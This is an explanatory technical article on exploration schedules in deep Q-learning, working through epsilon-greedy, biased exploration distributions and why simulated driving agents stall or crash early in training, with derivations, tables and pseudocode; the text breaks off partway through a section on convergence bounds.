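# Biased exploration schedules in deep Q-learning and early collisions in safety-critical tasks

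## How a deep Q-network learns from random actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. In deep Q-learning, a neural network estimates the long-term reward of each available action, and the agent gradually shifts to choosing the action with the highest estimate. At first these estimates are arbitrary, so the agent acts mostly at random, usually with every action equally likely. Some designers bias these early choices towards an action the task requires, or let a demonstrator make some of the choices for a while. In driving tasks the required action is often acceleration, and a car that accelerates before it has learned to brake will crash often early in training. Whether these crashes help the agent depends on how Q-learning updates its estimates from a single experience.

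An agent drives a simulated car behind another car. At short, regular intervals it observes the *state*, which here is the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead and how fast that gap is changing. It then picks one of the six actions used in *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues, 2026): brake with 100, 70, 40 or 20 percent of full pressure, coast, or accelerate at full throttle. The simulator moves the traffic forward by one step and returns the next state and a *reward*, which is a single number. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and in the braking study it lasts 30 seconds unless a collision ends it sooner. A state after which nothing more can happen in the episode, such as a collision, is *terminal*.

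Hafidi and colleagues penalised collisions, abrupt changes of brake pressure and following too closely, and rewarded smooth braking and a safe gap, which they set at roughly two seconds' travel or a little more. The arithmetic below uses a simpler, illustrative scale of +1 for a step at a safe gap, −1 for a step too close and −100 for a collision.

Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the value in the braking study, a penalty of −100 counts as −90 after one step, about −35 after ten and about −4 after thirty. The *Q-value* Q(s, a) is the agent's estimate of the discounted sum of rewards that will follow if it takes action a in state s and chooses as well as it can from then on. An agent with correct Q-values would only need to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

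### One crash, worked by hand

Each step of driving yields a *transition*: a state s, an action a, a reward r and a next state s′. From it Q-learning computes a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. This is the *Bellman target*. The intuition, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain it, is that if the true values at the next step were known, the best choice now would be the action with the highest expected sum of this kind. When s′ is terminal no next action exists, and the target is the reward alone. The algorithm then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards the target:

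$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,y - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Suppose the car is in state B, moving fast and close behind the car ahead. Early in training, the agent's estimates are still partly arbitrary. In B they are 4 for accelerating, 3 for full braking, 2, 1 and 0 for the weaker levels of braking, and −2 for coasting. The agent accelerates and hits the car ahead. The reward is −100 and the next state is terminal, so the target is y = −100. With α = 0.1, the estimate for accelerating in B changes from 4, the highest of the six, to 4 + 0.1 × (−100 − 4) = −6.4, the lowest.

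One step earlier, the car was in state A, already too close, and accelerated into B for a reward of −1. Suppose the estimate for accelerating in A is 2 and the algorithm replays this step after the crash. The highest value in B is now 3, for full braking, so the target is −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 and the estimate moves from 2 to 1.97. The −100 for the crash does not enter this calculation. Before the crash, the target would have been −1 + 0.9 × 4 = 2.6, so the crash lowered it, but only by removing the inflated value of 4 for accelerating in B.

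That small correction is right if full braking in B would have saved the car. If no action in B could have prevented the collision, the agent has to learn this one action at a time. The target for accelerating in A falls to about −1 + 0.9 × (−100) = −91 only when all six action values in B have fallen close to −100. Sutton and Barto (2018) illustrate the same slowness in the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, using a reward instead of a penalty. Their agent walks through a grid in which every value starts at 0 and only reaching the goal gives a reward. After the first successful walk, a one-step method has strengthened only the last move before the goal, whereas a ten-step method has strengthened the last ten. This slowness is a problem for a car because the mistake that makes a collision unavoidable may happen well before the impact.

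### From a table to a network

No table can hold a separate entry for every combination of speed and gap. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs the Q-values of all available actions at once, six in the car's case. Mnih and colleagues built theirs to play Atari games from screen images. A simpler network is enough when the input already consists of speeds and distances. Wolf, Kurzer and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Behavior Generation for Autonomous Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used four fully connected hidden layers for a highway agent with five actions. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference (y − Q(s, a))². Since all states share those weights, training on a crash at one speed and gap also changes the estimates for similar speeds and gaps, which can make them more or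 less accurate.

The agent stores transitions in a *replay memory* and trains on small random batches of them. Each experience can then serve many updates, and a random batch mixes moments that would otherwise arrive in long, nearly identical runs. Replay also dampens a feedback loop that Mnih and colleagues illustrate with a game. If moving left currently looks best, the new data come mostly from the left-hand side, and the network trains on little else. Their algorithm sampled uniformly from a memory of the latest million frames, so a crash was no more likely to be drawn than any uneventful moment, but it could be drawn repeatedly. In the worked example, the car passed state A before it had crashed in B, and replay lets the algorithm go back to A after the crash.

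Another difficulty is that the target y contains Q-values, so each adjustment of the network would also shift the target. DQN therefore computes its targets with a *target network*, a copy of the main network. The copy's weights stay frozen while the main network trains, except that DQN periodically replaces them with the main network's current weights. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) copied the weights every 7,500 updates.

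The maximum in the target adds a bias of its own. If six actions are in truth equally good but the estimates contain random errors, the largest estimate will usually be one with a positive error. According to van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 make the maximum of m such estimates overshoot by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average. For the car's six actions that comes to 5/7, or about 0.71. Their correction, *double DQN*, lets the main network pick the best next action and takes that action's value from the target network:

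$$y = r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{target}}\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_{\text{main}}(s', a')\big)$$

When an action looks best only because of a chance error in the main network, the target network then has a fair chance of giving it a less inflated estimate. This only partly corrects overestimation, because the target network is an older version of the main one and shares many of its errors. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two Q-functions side by side, using each to supply values for the other's targets. This reduced overestimation further and outperformed double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games.

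### Epsilon-greedy action and its decay

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value would tend to repeat its first lucky guess. The usual safeguard is the *epsilon-greedy* rule: with probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value, the greedy action. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Sampling Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning through Preference-Guided Stochastic Exploration*, write the rule in a general form. In slightly condensed notation it gives action a in state s the probability

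$$\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathbf{1}[a = a^*] + \epsilon\,\eta(a \mid s)$$

Here a* is the greedy action, the bracketed term equals 1 for that action and 0 for the others, and η is the *exploration distribution*, which gives the probability of each action when the agent chooses randomly. In the standard rule η is uniform, so each of the car's six actions has probability 1/6. Because the greedy action can also be chosen at random, its total probability is 1 − ε + ε/6, while each of the other five has probability ε/6.

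The *exploration schedule* is the plan by which ε, the exploration distribution or both change during training. Mnih and colleagues left the distribution uniform and lowered ε in a straight line from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames, then held it at 0.1 for the remaining nine million. At frame t of the decline, ε = 1 − 0.9 × t/1,000,000. For a car with six actions that schedule gives these probabilities at each decision:

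| Frames so far | ε | Greedy action | Each other action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 250,000 | 0.775 | 35.4% | 12.9% |
| 500,000 | 0.55 | 54.2% | 9.2% |
| 1,000,000 and after | 0.10 | 91.7% | 1.7% |

At ε = 1, the Q-values don't affect how the car drives. On average, it accelerates on one step in six, coasts on one and brakes on the other four, so it can stand still for a long time.

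### The policy that drives and the policy that learns

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and Q-learning involves two. The *behaviour policy* selects the car's actions during training, including the random ones. The learned policy is greedy, meaning it always takes the action with the highest Q-value. Sutton and Barto use the term *off-policy* for learning the values of one policy while following another.

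Q-learning differs from on-policy methods by using the maximum in the Bellman target. In the worked example, the car accelerated in B, but the target for A used the value of full braking, which the car had not tried on that occasion. An on-policy method such as Expected Sarsa averages over the actions the behaviour policy might take next. At ε = 1, the average of the six values in B after the crash is −0.4, so the target for A becomes −1 + 0.9 × (−0.4) = −1.36, compared with 1.7 under Q-learning. The on-policy target includes the risk that the car will choose a bad action in B, which Q-learning's target leaves out.

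The agent can therefore learn from actions that its own policy would never choose, and the formula is the same whether a uniform draw, a lopsided draw or a human driver produced them. For Q-values in a table, the estimates provably converge to the true values with probability 1 if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink suitably. The agent does not have to try all actions equally often, so a designer has a good deal of freedom to favour one action early on. The proof does not cover neural networks, however. Mnih and colleagues cite earlier work in which Q-learning with such networks diverged, and a network's estimates are also likely to be poor for situations that rarely enter the replay memory.

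Q-learning assumes that the agent will make no mistakes in the future, which can cause accidents while the agent is still exploring. In a well-known textbook exercise, an agent has to cross a grid that runs along a cliff. Q-learning learns the quick path right at the edge, which is safe for an agent that never takes a random step. Sarsa, an on-policy method, learns a path farther from the edge. If the Q-learning agent keeps exploring with epsilon-greedy, it occasionally falls off, even though its path is the better one once exploration stops. A car that has learned to follow closely could crash for the same reason if it randomly accelerates at the wrong moment.

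Such a crash is a *training collision*, one that happens while the agent is learning rather than in the final test. Training and test collisions need separate counts because the agent follows a different policy in each phase. At ten decisions per second, a 30-second training episode has 300 decisions, and with ε = 0.1 about 30 of them will be random, however good the Q-values have become. A test normally switches exploration off, or nearly off, to measure the learned policy alone. Hafidi and colleagues ran their trained agent through 1,000 randomly generated scenarios, and all but one lasted the full 30 seconds, a failure rate of 0.1 percent. That rate excludes training collisions, and an equally good test result could follow a few dozen of them or many thousands. Outside a simulator, each one would damage a real car.

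## Why uniform random actions can leave a car standing still

A car that starts from rest cannot finish a drive unless the agent accelerates, so accelerating is an *essential action*, one that every successful episode requires. An agent can fail to make use of an essential action for two reasons, which call for different remedies. In *random stalling*, the agent sometimes accelerates, but its other random actions keep cancelling the effect, so the car hardly gains speed and the agent collects almost no experience of driving. In *learned stalling*, the car has moved often enough to crash, and the agent has come to estimate that standing still is better than driving. The car is stationary in both cases, but the number of earlier collisions in the training log should distinguish them, since it is low in random stalling and high in learned stalling.

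### Four ways to brake and one to accelerate

Four of the six actions in the braking study brake the car, at different strengths, and only one accelerates it. In a toy model, the car's speed takes the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. Accelerating adds one level, coasting changes nothing, and any braking action removes one level, or does nothing at level 0. At ε = 1, the agent chooses uniformly at random, so a moving car speeds up with probability 1/6 and slows down with probability 4/6, losing half a level per step on average.

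In the long run, the car climbs from level k to level k + 1 as often as it drops back again. If π_k is the share of time the car spends at level k, then

$$\pi_k \cdot \tfrac{1}{6} = \pi_{k+1} \cdot \tfrac{4}{6}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\pi_k$$

The car spends a quarter as much time at each level as at the level below it. The shares must add up to 1, so π_0 = 3/4, and the share of time at level k or above is (1/4)^k. The car therefore stands still three quarters of the time and is at level 5 or above on one step in 1,024.

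The average wait before the car first reaches a given speed level grows just as fast. The agent accelerates once in six steps on average and brakes four times as often, and it must regain any speed lost to braking before it can climb further. If h_k is the average number of steps from level k to level k + 1, then h_0 = 6 and h_k = 6 + 4h_{k−1}. The table shows the sums of these waits for a car starting from rest. The last column is for an agent with one accelerating, one braking and one neutral action.

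| Speed level | Share of time at or above it | Average steps to reach it | Average steps with one brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 36 | 9 |
| 3 | 1/64 | 162 | 18 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 | 2,718 | 45 |
| 10 | 1/1,048,576 | 2,796,180 | 165 |

At ten decisions per second, 2,718 steps take about four and a half minutes. A 30-second episode has 300 steps, so if every episode starts from rest, only about one in ten will reach level 5. Reaching level 10 would take 78 hours of uninterrupted random driving.

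The action set in the last column comes from *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* (2021), which describes a deep Q-learning agent that can accelerate at 3 m/s², hold its speed or decelerate at 3 m/s², for 0.4 seconds at a time. Each choice changes the speed by at most 1.2 m/s, and random choices are no more likely to slow the car than to speed it up. Such an agent would take about 18 seconds on average to reach 6 m/s, five increments above standstill. Whether random actions leave the car standing still thus depends heavily on the action set. Giving the agent finer control of the brakes but not of the throttle also makes it harder for the car to get going. Dabney, Ostrovski and Barreto (2020), in *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration*, mention the general problem that uniform sampling can push an agent in one direction if many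 actions have the same effect.

The model leaves out several properties of real cars. In most cars, full braking removes more speed per second than full throttle adds, which would make the car stand still more often, while braking at 20 percent removes less. A coasting car also slows down a little, and engines and brakes take time to respond. The model also assumes that every action is random. Once ε falls, the car's speed depends heavily on which action the untrained network happens to rank first. If that action is a brake, then at ε = 0.5 the car accelerates with probability 1/12 and brakes with probability 10/12, and the share of time at level 5 or above drops to one step in 100,000. If it is acceleration, the car gains speed on average and random actions no longer keep it standing still.

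### When random exploration is enough

In *When Simple Exploration is Sample Efficient*, Liu and Brunskill (2018) asked which tasks an agent can learn by acting at random for a fixed period and then switching to its greedy policy. In this schedule, ε drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. They count random exploration as efficient if the number of steps it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the task, such as with the square or cube of the number of states. If the number grows exponentially, for example by doubling with each added state, exploration soon requires too many steps to be feasible.

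Their measure of exploration is the *covering length*, the number of steps an agent needs to try every action in every state at least once with probability one half, whatever its starting point. An earlier theorem by Even-Dar and Mansour shows that Q-learning with a table converges in polynomial time if the covering length is polynomial. Liu and Brunskill prove that for random actions the covering length L is at most

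$$L \le 8A\ln(4SA)\left(\frac{2\ln(2/\phi_{\min})}{\ln\frac{2}{2-\lambda}}+1\right)\sum_s \frac{1}{\phi(s)}$$

for S states and A actions. Here φ(s) is the long-run share of time that random behaviour spends in state s, and φ_min is the smallest of these shares. The number λ comes from the flow of random movement between states and is small when two parts of the task connect only through a bottleneck. The sum at the end matters most for the car. On the speed ladder, 1/φ(s) quadruples with every level, so the bound grows exponentially with the top speed the agent has to explore.

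The bound stays polynomial when a task has *locally symmetric actions*, meaning that for any two states, each action leading from one to the other has a counterpart that leads back with the same probability. Most grid worlds have this property. Liu and Brunskill argue that the Atari game Pong approximately has it too, which may explain why epsilon-greedy works well there. A speed ladder with one accelerating and one braking action also has it. Adding three more braking actions breaks the symmetry, because one action then leads up a level and four lead down.

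Their example of a hard task is a chain. The agent starts at the left end of a row of n + 1 states and has two actions, one that moves it one state to the right and one that sends it back to the start. Reaching the right end takes n correct choices in a row. An agent that chooses at random needs 2^(n+1) − 2 steps on average, which is 62 for n = 5 and about 2.1 million for n = 20. An agent that always moved right would need only 20 steps in the longer chain, so a short route to the goal does not make random exploration efficient. Using greedy actions earlier does not help in tasks like this, and probably hurts, because for a very long time the greedy choice undoes the agent's progress. In the toy car model, braking removes only one level instead of all of them, but with four brake actions and one accelerator action, the waiting time still grows exponentially.

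These results concern movement between states and leave out rewards, which can also make exploration easier or harder. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, analyse *myopic exploration*, a class of rules that add randomness to the current policy without regard to what the agent is still uncertain about. Epsilon-greedy belongs to it. They define a *myopic exploration gap* α for each greedy policy π the agent might currently hold. For a task small enough to store in a table, it is

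$$\alpha = \max_{\pi',\,c\ge 1}\ \frac{V^{\pi'}-V^{\pi}}{\sqrt{c}}$$

where V is the expected total reward of an episode and π′ is any other policy. The number c must be large enough that the exploring agent tries every action in every state at least 1/c times as often as π and π′ do. The gap is therefore large if some clearly better policy lies within easy reach of the agent's random deviations. The number of episodes in which the agent keeps returning to inferior policies grows with 1/α², and Dann and colleagues prove that no analysis can improve much on this. In the worst case, 1/α² grows like (A/ε)^H, where H is the number of steps in an episode.

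In the example grid, the agent has exactly 13 steps to reach a goal. If only the goal gives a reward, the agent must find the whole route by chance. With four possible moves and ε = 1, 1/α² is then about 268 million for many inferior policies. Small rewards placed every three steps along the route reduce this to at most about 43,000, because the agent needs only three correct moves to find an improvement. If the small rewards lead to a different corner, however, the agent learns to collect them and gets stuck there, and the gap α is as small as it was without them.

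A reward for speed acts like the helpful trail. A random agent reaches the first speed level on a quarter of its steps, and if that level is rewarded, the agent can learn to accelerate long before it has completed a drive. A reward for never braking hard could act like the misleading trail, because a stationary car receives it in full. A speed bonus that adds reward for every gain in speed and subtracts the same amount for every loss cancels out by the time the car has stopped again. Dann and colleagues show that such *potential-based* rewards leave the exploration gap unchanged in tabular tasks. They attribute the practical success of these rewards to how they interact with the agent's initial estimates.

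Neither analysis covers a standard DQN. Liu and Brunskill assume a table of Q-values, and Dann and colleagues assume an algorithm that refits its estimates to all past data after every episode and keeps ε constant. The theory is more useful for recognising a hard task than for predicting how many steps a network will need.

### When standing still has the higher value

Learned stalling can occur even if the car has no trouble gaining speed. Suppose standing still costs i points per step, and a crash costs C points and ends the episode. While the car moves, it crashes with probability p on each step and otherwise neither gains nor loses points. If the episode is long enough to treat as endless, the values of standing still and of moving are

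$$V_{\text{stand}} = -\frac{i}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{move}} = -pC + (1-p)\,\gamma V_{\text{move}} = -\frac{pC}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Standing still is therefore the better choice whenever

$$i < \frac{pC\,(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

Without an idle penalty (i = 0), standing still wins as soon as moving carries any risk at all. For a crash penalty of 100, the idle penalty has to exceed these values to make moving worthwhile:

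| Chance of a crash per step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 3.45 | 0.84 |
| 100% | 10 | 1 |

The last row gives an upper limit of C(1 − γ) for the idle penalty. Above it, even driving straight into an obstacle scores better than waiting. Below it, whether moving scores better than waiting depends on how well the agent drives. With γ = 0.9, an idle penalty of 1 is enough to make moving better for an agent that crashes on 1 percent of its steps, but not for a beginner that crashes on 5 percent. Rewards for progress or for reaching a destination also favour moving, but only once the agent has found them.

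*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) uses a similar comparison to check reward functions for whole journeys. It calculates the mix of successful drives and drives that crash halfway at which a reward function rates driving and idling as equal. In one calculation, driving scored higher than idling as long as the car completed more than one journey for every three crashes. For journeys of one kilometre, this threshold equals one collision every 0.83 km. A reward function can therefore also err in the opposite direction and favour driving when it is far too dangerous.

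The crash probability in the inequality describes the agent's current driving, which is worst early in training. An on-policy method evaluates this poor driving, but Q-learning is in principle less affected by it, because its target assumes the best next action, which could be braking if the car is slow and has room ahead. The agent still has to learn the value of that action from experience. Once standing still has become the greedy choice, the car moves only when a random action accelerates it, and braking soon stops it again. The learned stalling then leads to stalling under random actions too, and the replay memory fills with transitions in which nothing happens.

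The clearest published descriptions of learned stalling come from agents trained with *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), not DQN. PPO is an on-policy method that directly makes actions more likely when their results are better than a separate value estimate, and less likely when they are worse. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) used PPO in the simulator GPUDrive, where a single policy controlled up to 64 cars in each recorded traffic scene. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for each collision and each time it left the road. Collisions did not end the episode, so one car could collect several penalties.

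In an appendix, Cornelisse and colleagues explain how such agents can end up standing still. A car that acts randomly is far more likely to hit a road edge than to reach its destination, so most of the feedback is negative. The value estimate may then become too pessimistic, and training lowers the probability of the actions that led to penalties, such as strong acceleration. The agent learns to stay on the road by not moving. The toy model's surplus of braking actions cannot explain this, because each car had seven accelerations to choose from, evenly spaced from −4 to 4. In both situations, however, random driving almost never succeeds.

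In the appendix, Cornelisse and colleagues advise making sure that agents receive enough positive feedback early on, for instance by rewarding varied actions more strongly in PPO. Another option is to remove a car from the scene without penalty when it collides. The car then loses only the chance to reach its destination, and the value estimate cannot become too pessimistic. They present this as practical guidance and give no figures on how often agents froze. Their own agents kept the penalties and still reached 99.8 percent of their destinations in unseen scenes, so collision penalties do not make freezing inevitable.

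Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues (*MILER*, 2026) had the same concern when training an off-road driving policy with PPO. They introduced the penalties gradually so that the agent would not settle on standing still, which "may appear to be the safest policy".

### Remedies that keep the random draw uniform

If the two explanations are right, a change that affects only one kind of stalling should help only where that kind occurs. Several remedies don't change the exploration distribution, so they allow a rough test of this.

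| Remedy | Random stalling | Learned stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Starting in motion | Helps for a short time | No direct help, may add early crashes |
| Minimum speed | Prevents it | Prevents it |
| Idle penalty | Leaves random actions as they are | Makes standing still less attractive |
| Repeating each action | Makes sustained acceleration likelier | No direct help |
| Ramping up penalties | Leaves random actions as they are | Makes early crashes cheaper |

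**Starting in motion** means the agent does not have to accelerate from rest. In the toy model, though, a car that starts at level 5 stops after ten random steps on average, or one second. The agent gets a little driving experience in every episode but does not learn from it how to set off. Steinecker and colleagues randomized the initial speed, position, heading and steering angle, partly to expose the agent to situations it might never reach by following its own policy.

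A related remedy is to start close to the goal, so that a short lucky sequence of actions can reach it. In *Adapting Reinforcement Learning for Path Planning in Constrained Parking Scenarios*, Tao, Paparusso and colleagues (2026) trained a parking agent with PPO in eight stages, beginning near the parking space and moving the starting point farther away. Without these stages the agent almost never succeeded. Three of the task's eight actions drive forwards, three drive backwards and two only turn the wheels, so the difficulty comes from the length of the sequence, as in the chain, rather than from too many braking actions.

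A minimum speed prevents the agent from standing still. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) kept a simulated car between 1 and 5 m/s, partly because standing still is an excellent way to avoid collisions. Its agent learned with a table of Q-values, which makes it closer to DQN than the PPO studies are. The reward at each step equalled the car's speed, and a collision subtracted 100 points, as much as 20 steps at top speed would earn. A minimum speed rules out both kinds of stalling, but it can't be used to train an agent that sometimes has to stop, for example for a pedestrian.

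**An idle penalty** raises i in the inequality. Tao and colleagues deducted 0.2 points for an idle step and 3 for a collision and did not discount future rewards, so 15 idle steps lost as many points as a collision. *Generalizing Decision Making for Automated Driving with an Invariant Environment Representation* penalises driving above or below a speed limit of 50 km/h, with larger penalties for larger deviations, so standing still also incurs a large penalty. Neither kind of penalty makes a uniformly random agent accelerate more often. Either can work only after the car has moved often enough for the agent to discover that moving is penalised less.

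The penalty also has to differ between standing and moving. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka (2019), in *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving*, subtracted a constant 0.1 at every step to discourage their car from stopping. If a penalty of c applies on every step, whether the car moves or not, then in the comparison above standing still gives the higher return as long as c is less than C(1 − γ)/γ, whatever the crash probability. Under those assumptions, a constant penalty favors moving only when it is large enough that the agent gains by crashing to end the episode. Chen and colleagues also gave the agent a reward equal to its speed, up to a limit, and this probably did more to keep the car moving.

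Steinecker and colleagues instead ended an episode when the car stood still and gave no reward for stopping short of the goal, so a stationary agent lost any further reward. This works only if the expected return from driving on is positive. If expected penalties outweigh rewards, the agent does better by ending the episode early, which is another reason to keep penalties low at first.

Repeating each action for several steps makes random behaviour less jittery. If the agent in the toy model holds every action for four steps, one acceleration takes the car from rest to level 4. The average time to reach that level falls from 672 steps to 24, and the car is at level 4 or above at a quarter of its decision points instead of one in 256. But the agent still brakes four times as often as it accelerates, so the car is stationary at three quarters of its decision points, as before.

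Under ordinary epsilon-greedy, every sequence of k random actions has the same probability, (ε/A)^k, so the chance of five accelerations in a row is 1 in 7,776 when ε = 1 and there are A = 6 actions. Dabney and colleagues instead draw a random action and repeat it for a random number of steps n, with probability proportional to 1/n². Most repetitions are short, but about one in 45 newly drawn actions is an acceleration lasting at least five steps.

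Dabney and colleagues compared uniform random choice with random repetition on four small control problems with rare rewards, including the mountain car, an underpowered car that has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Random repetition clearly improved learning on all four. On 57 Atari games, it reduced the average shortfall against human players from 0.102 to 0.077 for one advanced agent and from 0.143 to 0.130 for Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, with little or no loss on the easier games. Random repetition therefore addresses a real weakness of uniform random choice, but Dabney and colleagues expect it to do worse where obstacles end the episode. A car that keeps accelerating towards the vehicle ahead faces such an obstacle. *State-Novelty Guided Action Persistence in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a fixed distribution of durations was ineffective in complex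 tasks, especially those involving a lot of physical contact, and that choosing the duration according to how unfamiliar the current state was gave better results.

Driving studies provide evidence that repeating actions helps, but they also changed other parts of the training. Tao and colleagues let their parking agent choose four steps at a time, which raised its success rate from 62.7 to 92.2 percent and cut the average number of direction changes from 53.4 to 4.3. A standard DQN without this grouping almost never succeeded. The four steps need not be identical, so part of the gain may come from having fewer decisions to make. Chen and colleagues held each action for four frames, and found that the car had difficulty turning when they used ten. Their double DQN agent entered a busy roundabout in 80 percent of tests but never reached the final destination. The agent no longer stood still,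 but its random exploration also favoured actions with higher Q-values, so the improvement cannot be attributed to repetition alone.

**Ramping up the penalties** gradually keeps C low while p is high. The threshold in the inequality is proportional to C, so when the crash penalty is a tenth of its final size, a tenth of the idle penalty is enough to keep the agent moving. Steinecker and colleagues linearly increased their penalties for collisions, unsafe speeds and jerky driving over the first 2 percent of training. The finished policy drove two real vehicles for a total of 17.3 km without human intervention. PPO discards old experience after each round of updates, so a change in the penalty takes effect immediately. A DQN would keep training on stored crashes with the lower penalty until they left the replay memory, unless the designer recalculated their rewards.

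Of these remedies, only a minimum speed addresses the excess of braking actions in the random draw. A designer can correct the excess directly by drawing acceleration more often, but the car will then crash more often while the agent still drives poorly, which is the condition under which agents learn to stall.

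## Changing which random actions are drawn

A designer who wants the car to accelerate more often can leave ε as it is and change the exploration distribution η. Huang and colleagues point out that η can be any probability distribution over the actions, so it can favour acceleration. The greedy action then has probability 1 − ε + εη(a|s), and every other action has probability εη(a|s).

Lowering ε makes the car follow its Q-values more often, and early in training those are close to arbitrary. Changing η affects what the car does when it ignores its Q-values, so two agents with the same ε can explore quite differently. *Entropy* measures how evenly a distribution spreads over its options. Six equally likely actions have an entropy of 1.79 nats (the natural-logarithm unit). If acceleration has probability 0.8 and each other action 0.04, the entropy is 0.82 nats, about that of an even choice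 between two or three actions. *CoupVisor* (2026), which compares exploration rules for a DQN that advises a game player, records this entropy and a tally of the actions taken, because ε alone does not measure how much the agent explores.

### Strength, duration and handover

The distribution just described gives acceleration a probability of 80 percent and spreads the remaining 20 percent evenly over the other five actions. In the speed-level model, accelerating adds a level and any braking removes one, so the car gains an average of 0.80 − 4 × 0.04 = 0.64 levels per step while ε = 1. At that rate, it reaches level 5 in about 5/0.64 ≈ 8 steps. The exact average is 7.4 steps, because braking has no effect on a car at rest. The table gives the same calculation for other strengths of bias.

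| Probability of accelerating | Average change in level per step | Average steps to level 5 | Average steps between draws of full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 (uniform) | −0.50 | 2,718 | 6 |
| 1/3 | −0.20 | 101 | 7.5 |
| 1/2 | +0.10 | 23 | 10 |
| 0.80 | +0.64 | 7.4 | 25 |
| 0.95 | +0.91 | 5.4 | 100 |

A mild bias toward acceleration removes most of the wait. Doubling the probability of acceleration from 1/6 to 1/3 shortens the wait by a factor of 27, although the car still tends to lose speed once it is moving. At a probability of 4/9, or about 44 percent, the car tends to neither gain nor lose speed. Raising the probability from 80 to 95 percent shortens the wait by two steps and makes full braking a quarter as likely.

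The bias can also depend on the state. If it applies only at standstill, the car sets off quickly but soon loses speed, and still takes 1,098 steps on average to reach level 5. If it applies at every level below 5 and actions are drawn uniformly from level 5 up, the car reaches level 5 as fast as it does when the bias applies at every speed, and then stays near it. A designer who knows roughly what speed the agent needs for useful experience can therefore avoid pushing the car to top speed.

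The designer must also decide how long the guided phase lasts and whether it ends abruptly or gradually. The following pseudocode specifies neither.

```
b = biased distribution (accelerate 0.80, each other action 0.04)
u = uniform distribution (each action 1/6)
N = length of the guided phase in steps
M = length of the handover in steps (0 for an abrupt switch)

t = 0
for every step of every episode:
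    if t < N:             w = 1
    else if t < N + M:    w = 1 - (t - N) / M
    else:                 w = 0

    with probability epsilon(t):
        draw action a from  w * b + (1 - w) * u
    otherwise:
        a = action with the highest Q-value

    take a, observe reward r and next state s'
    store (s, a, r, s') in the replay memory
    train the network on a random batch from the memory
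    t = t + 1
```

The pseudocode counts steps rather than episodes because the number of transitions per episode varies widely. A car that mostly accelerates may crash after three seconds. At ten decisions per second, a hundred guided episodes of that length could yield 3,000 transitions, while a hundred full 30-second episodes would yield 30,000.

An abrupt switch changes the car's behaviour at once but the training data only slowly. If the replay memory holds 100,000 transitions and the guided phase filled it, half of each batch still comes from that phase 50,000 steps after the switch. The greater danger is that the car will stall again, as it would have without the guided phase, if its greedy action at rest is still to brake when the uniform draw returns. A sensible check is to switch exploration off for a few episodes and see whether the car sets off by itself.

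The schedule for ε can also end the guided phase early without the designer noticing. Suppose 80 percent of random actions accelerate the car, but the untrained network ranks a braking action highest at every speed. The car then accelerates with probability 0.8ε and brakes with probability 1 − ε + 0.16ε, so it gains speed on average only while ε is above 0.61. ε falls below that after about 434,000 frames on the schedule Mnih and colleagues used for Atari, and from then on the bias cannot keep the car moving.

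### Why Q-learning tolerates the bias

The exploration distribution does not appear in the Bellman target, so biasing the random actions changes which transitions the agent collects but not the target for a given transition.

In the worked crash example, Q-learning's target for accelerating in state A, where the car is already too close, stays at 1.7 under any exploration distribution. Expected Sarsa's on-policy target falls from −1.36 under uniform draws to −5.46 under the 80 percent rule with ε = 1. Expected Sarsa would therefore learn that A is a very bad state, which is true for a driver who nearly always accelerates. However, the exploration distribution partly affects a DQN with multi-step targets, because those targets include rewards from several later actions that the behaviour policy chose.

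Tabular Q-learning is guaranteed to converge as long as the agent keeps trying every action in every state, a result that *Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) credits to Watkins and Dayan. A finite guided phase cannot break this condition, even if the car only accelerates during it, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state afterwards.

### What finite data and a network change

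How fast the estimates converge does depend on the proportions. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a monograph, gives a bound for Q-learning with a table, when the agent follows a fixed behaviour policy in one unbroken run. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of steps that brings every Q-value within ξ of its true value is at most of the order

$$\frac{1}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)^4\xi^2}+\frac{t_{\text{mix}}}{\mu_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

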